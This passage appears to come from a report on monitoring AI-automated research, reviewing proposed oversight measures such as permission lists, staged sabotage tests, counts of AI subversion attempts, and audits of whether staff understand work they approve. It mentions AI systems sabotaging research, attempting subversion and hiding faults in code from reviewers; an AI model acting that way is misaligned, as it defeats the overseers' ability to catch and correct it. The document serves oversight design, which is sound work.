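Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of AI research, several of which concern oversight more than speed. The assessments in the table are based on the limits that Chan and colleagues describe and on how early each measure could be expected to change.

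| Measure | A bad sign | Would it change in time? |
|---|---|---|
| List of what AI may do without human approval | Agents gain permission to start major training runs alone | Yes, if the company updates the list before agents act, but formal approval may involve no real checking |
| Tests in which an AI tries to sabotage research on instruction | Monitoring catches fewer attempts | Yes, but staged sabotage may differ from the real thing |
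| Survey on AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Staff let AI choose research priorities or approve releases | Perhaps, if staff answer accurately |
| Record of how researchers spend their time | Checking takes less time while AI's output grows | Perhaps, but better tools also reduce checking time |
| Share of AI's work with faults, by how closely people checked it | Faults increase, especially in unchecked work | No, the faults have already got through |
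| Number of times AI tried to subvert research | Attempts become more frequent or serious | Often not, and better detection also raises the count |

The sabotage tests would solve the problem with Anthropic's count of blocked actions, because the testers know how many attempts there were. If monitoring caught 95 of 100 planted attempts one month and 80 the next, it would have become worse at catching those attempts, regardless of the total number of blocks each month. Changes to the permission list could give an even earlier warning. A company could decide in advance that certain permissions require an outside review, so that the alarm wouldn't depend on a statistical estimate.

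Some of this information could expose trade secrets or weaknesses, so Chan and colleagues suggest sharing it only with auditors or key government officials. They recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for several measures, including subversion incidents, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies but could hide the one that most needs attention. If incidents fell from 20 to 10 at each of four companies and rose from 20 to 60 at a fifth, the total would stay at 100.

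None of these measures tests whether people understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits to test this. An independent auditor would pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without help from AI. Together, they would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but not why the model behaves as it does, which nobody in the industry fully understands. If they failed, they would have to stop the research until they had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, their unit would not be allowed to release anything.

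This is the only proposal here with both an alarm and a response to it. But auditors could examine only a sample. If staff failed to understand 10% of projects, 20 random audits would have an 88% chance of finding at least one such project. At 2%, the chance would be only 33%. The audits are therefore better at detecting a general decline than a single dangerous project. Even people who understand a design well can miss a fault that an AI has hidden in the code.

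Outsiders can already track something similar in public software projects, and could update the figures every month without a company's permission. Bodkin and colleagues examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that code output had grown while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line. Code from automated accounts received far fewer comments per line. However, a reviewer with good automated tests may have less to comment on, and AI may write longer code. The decline is therefore a reason to look more closely at how people review code rather than proof that they understand it less.
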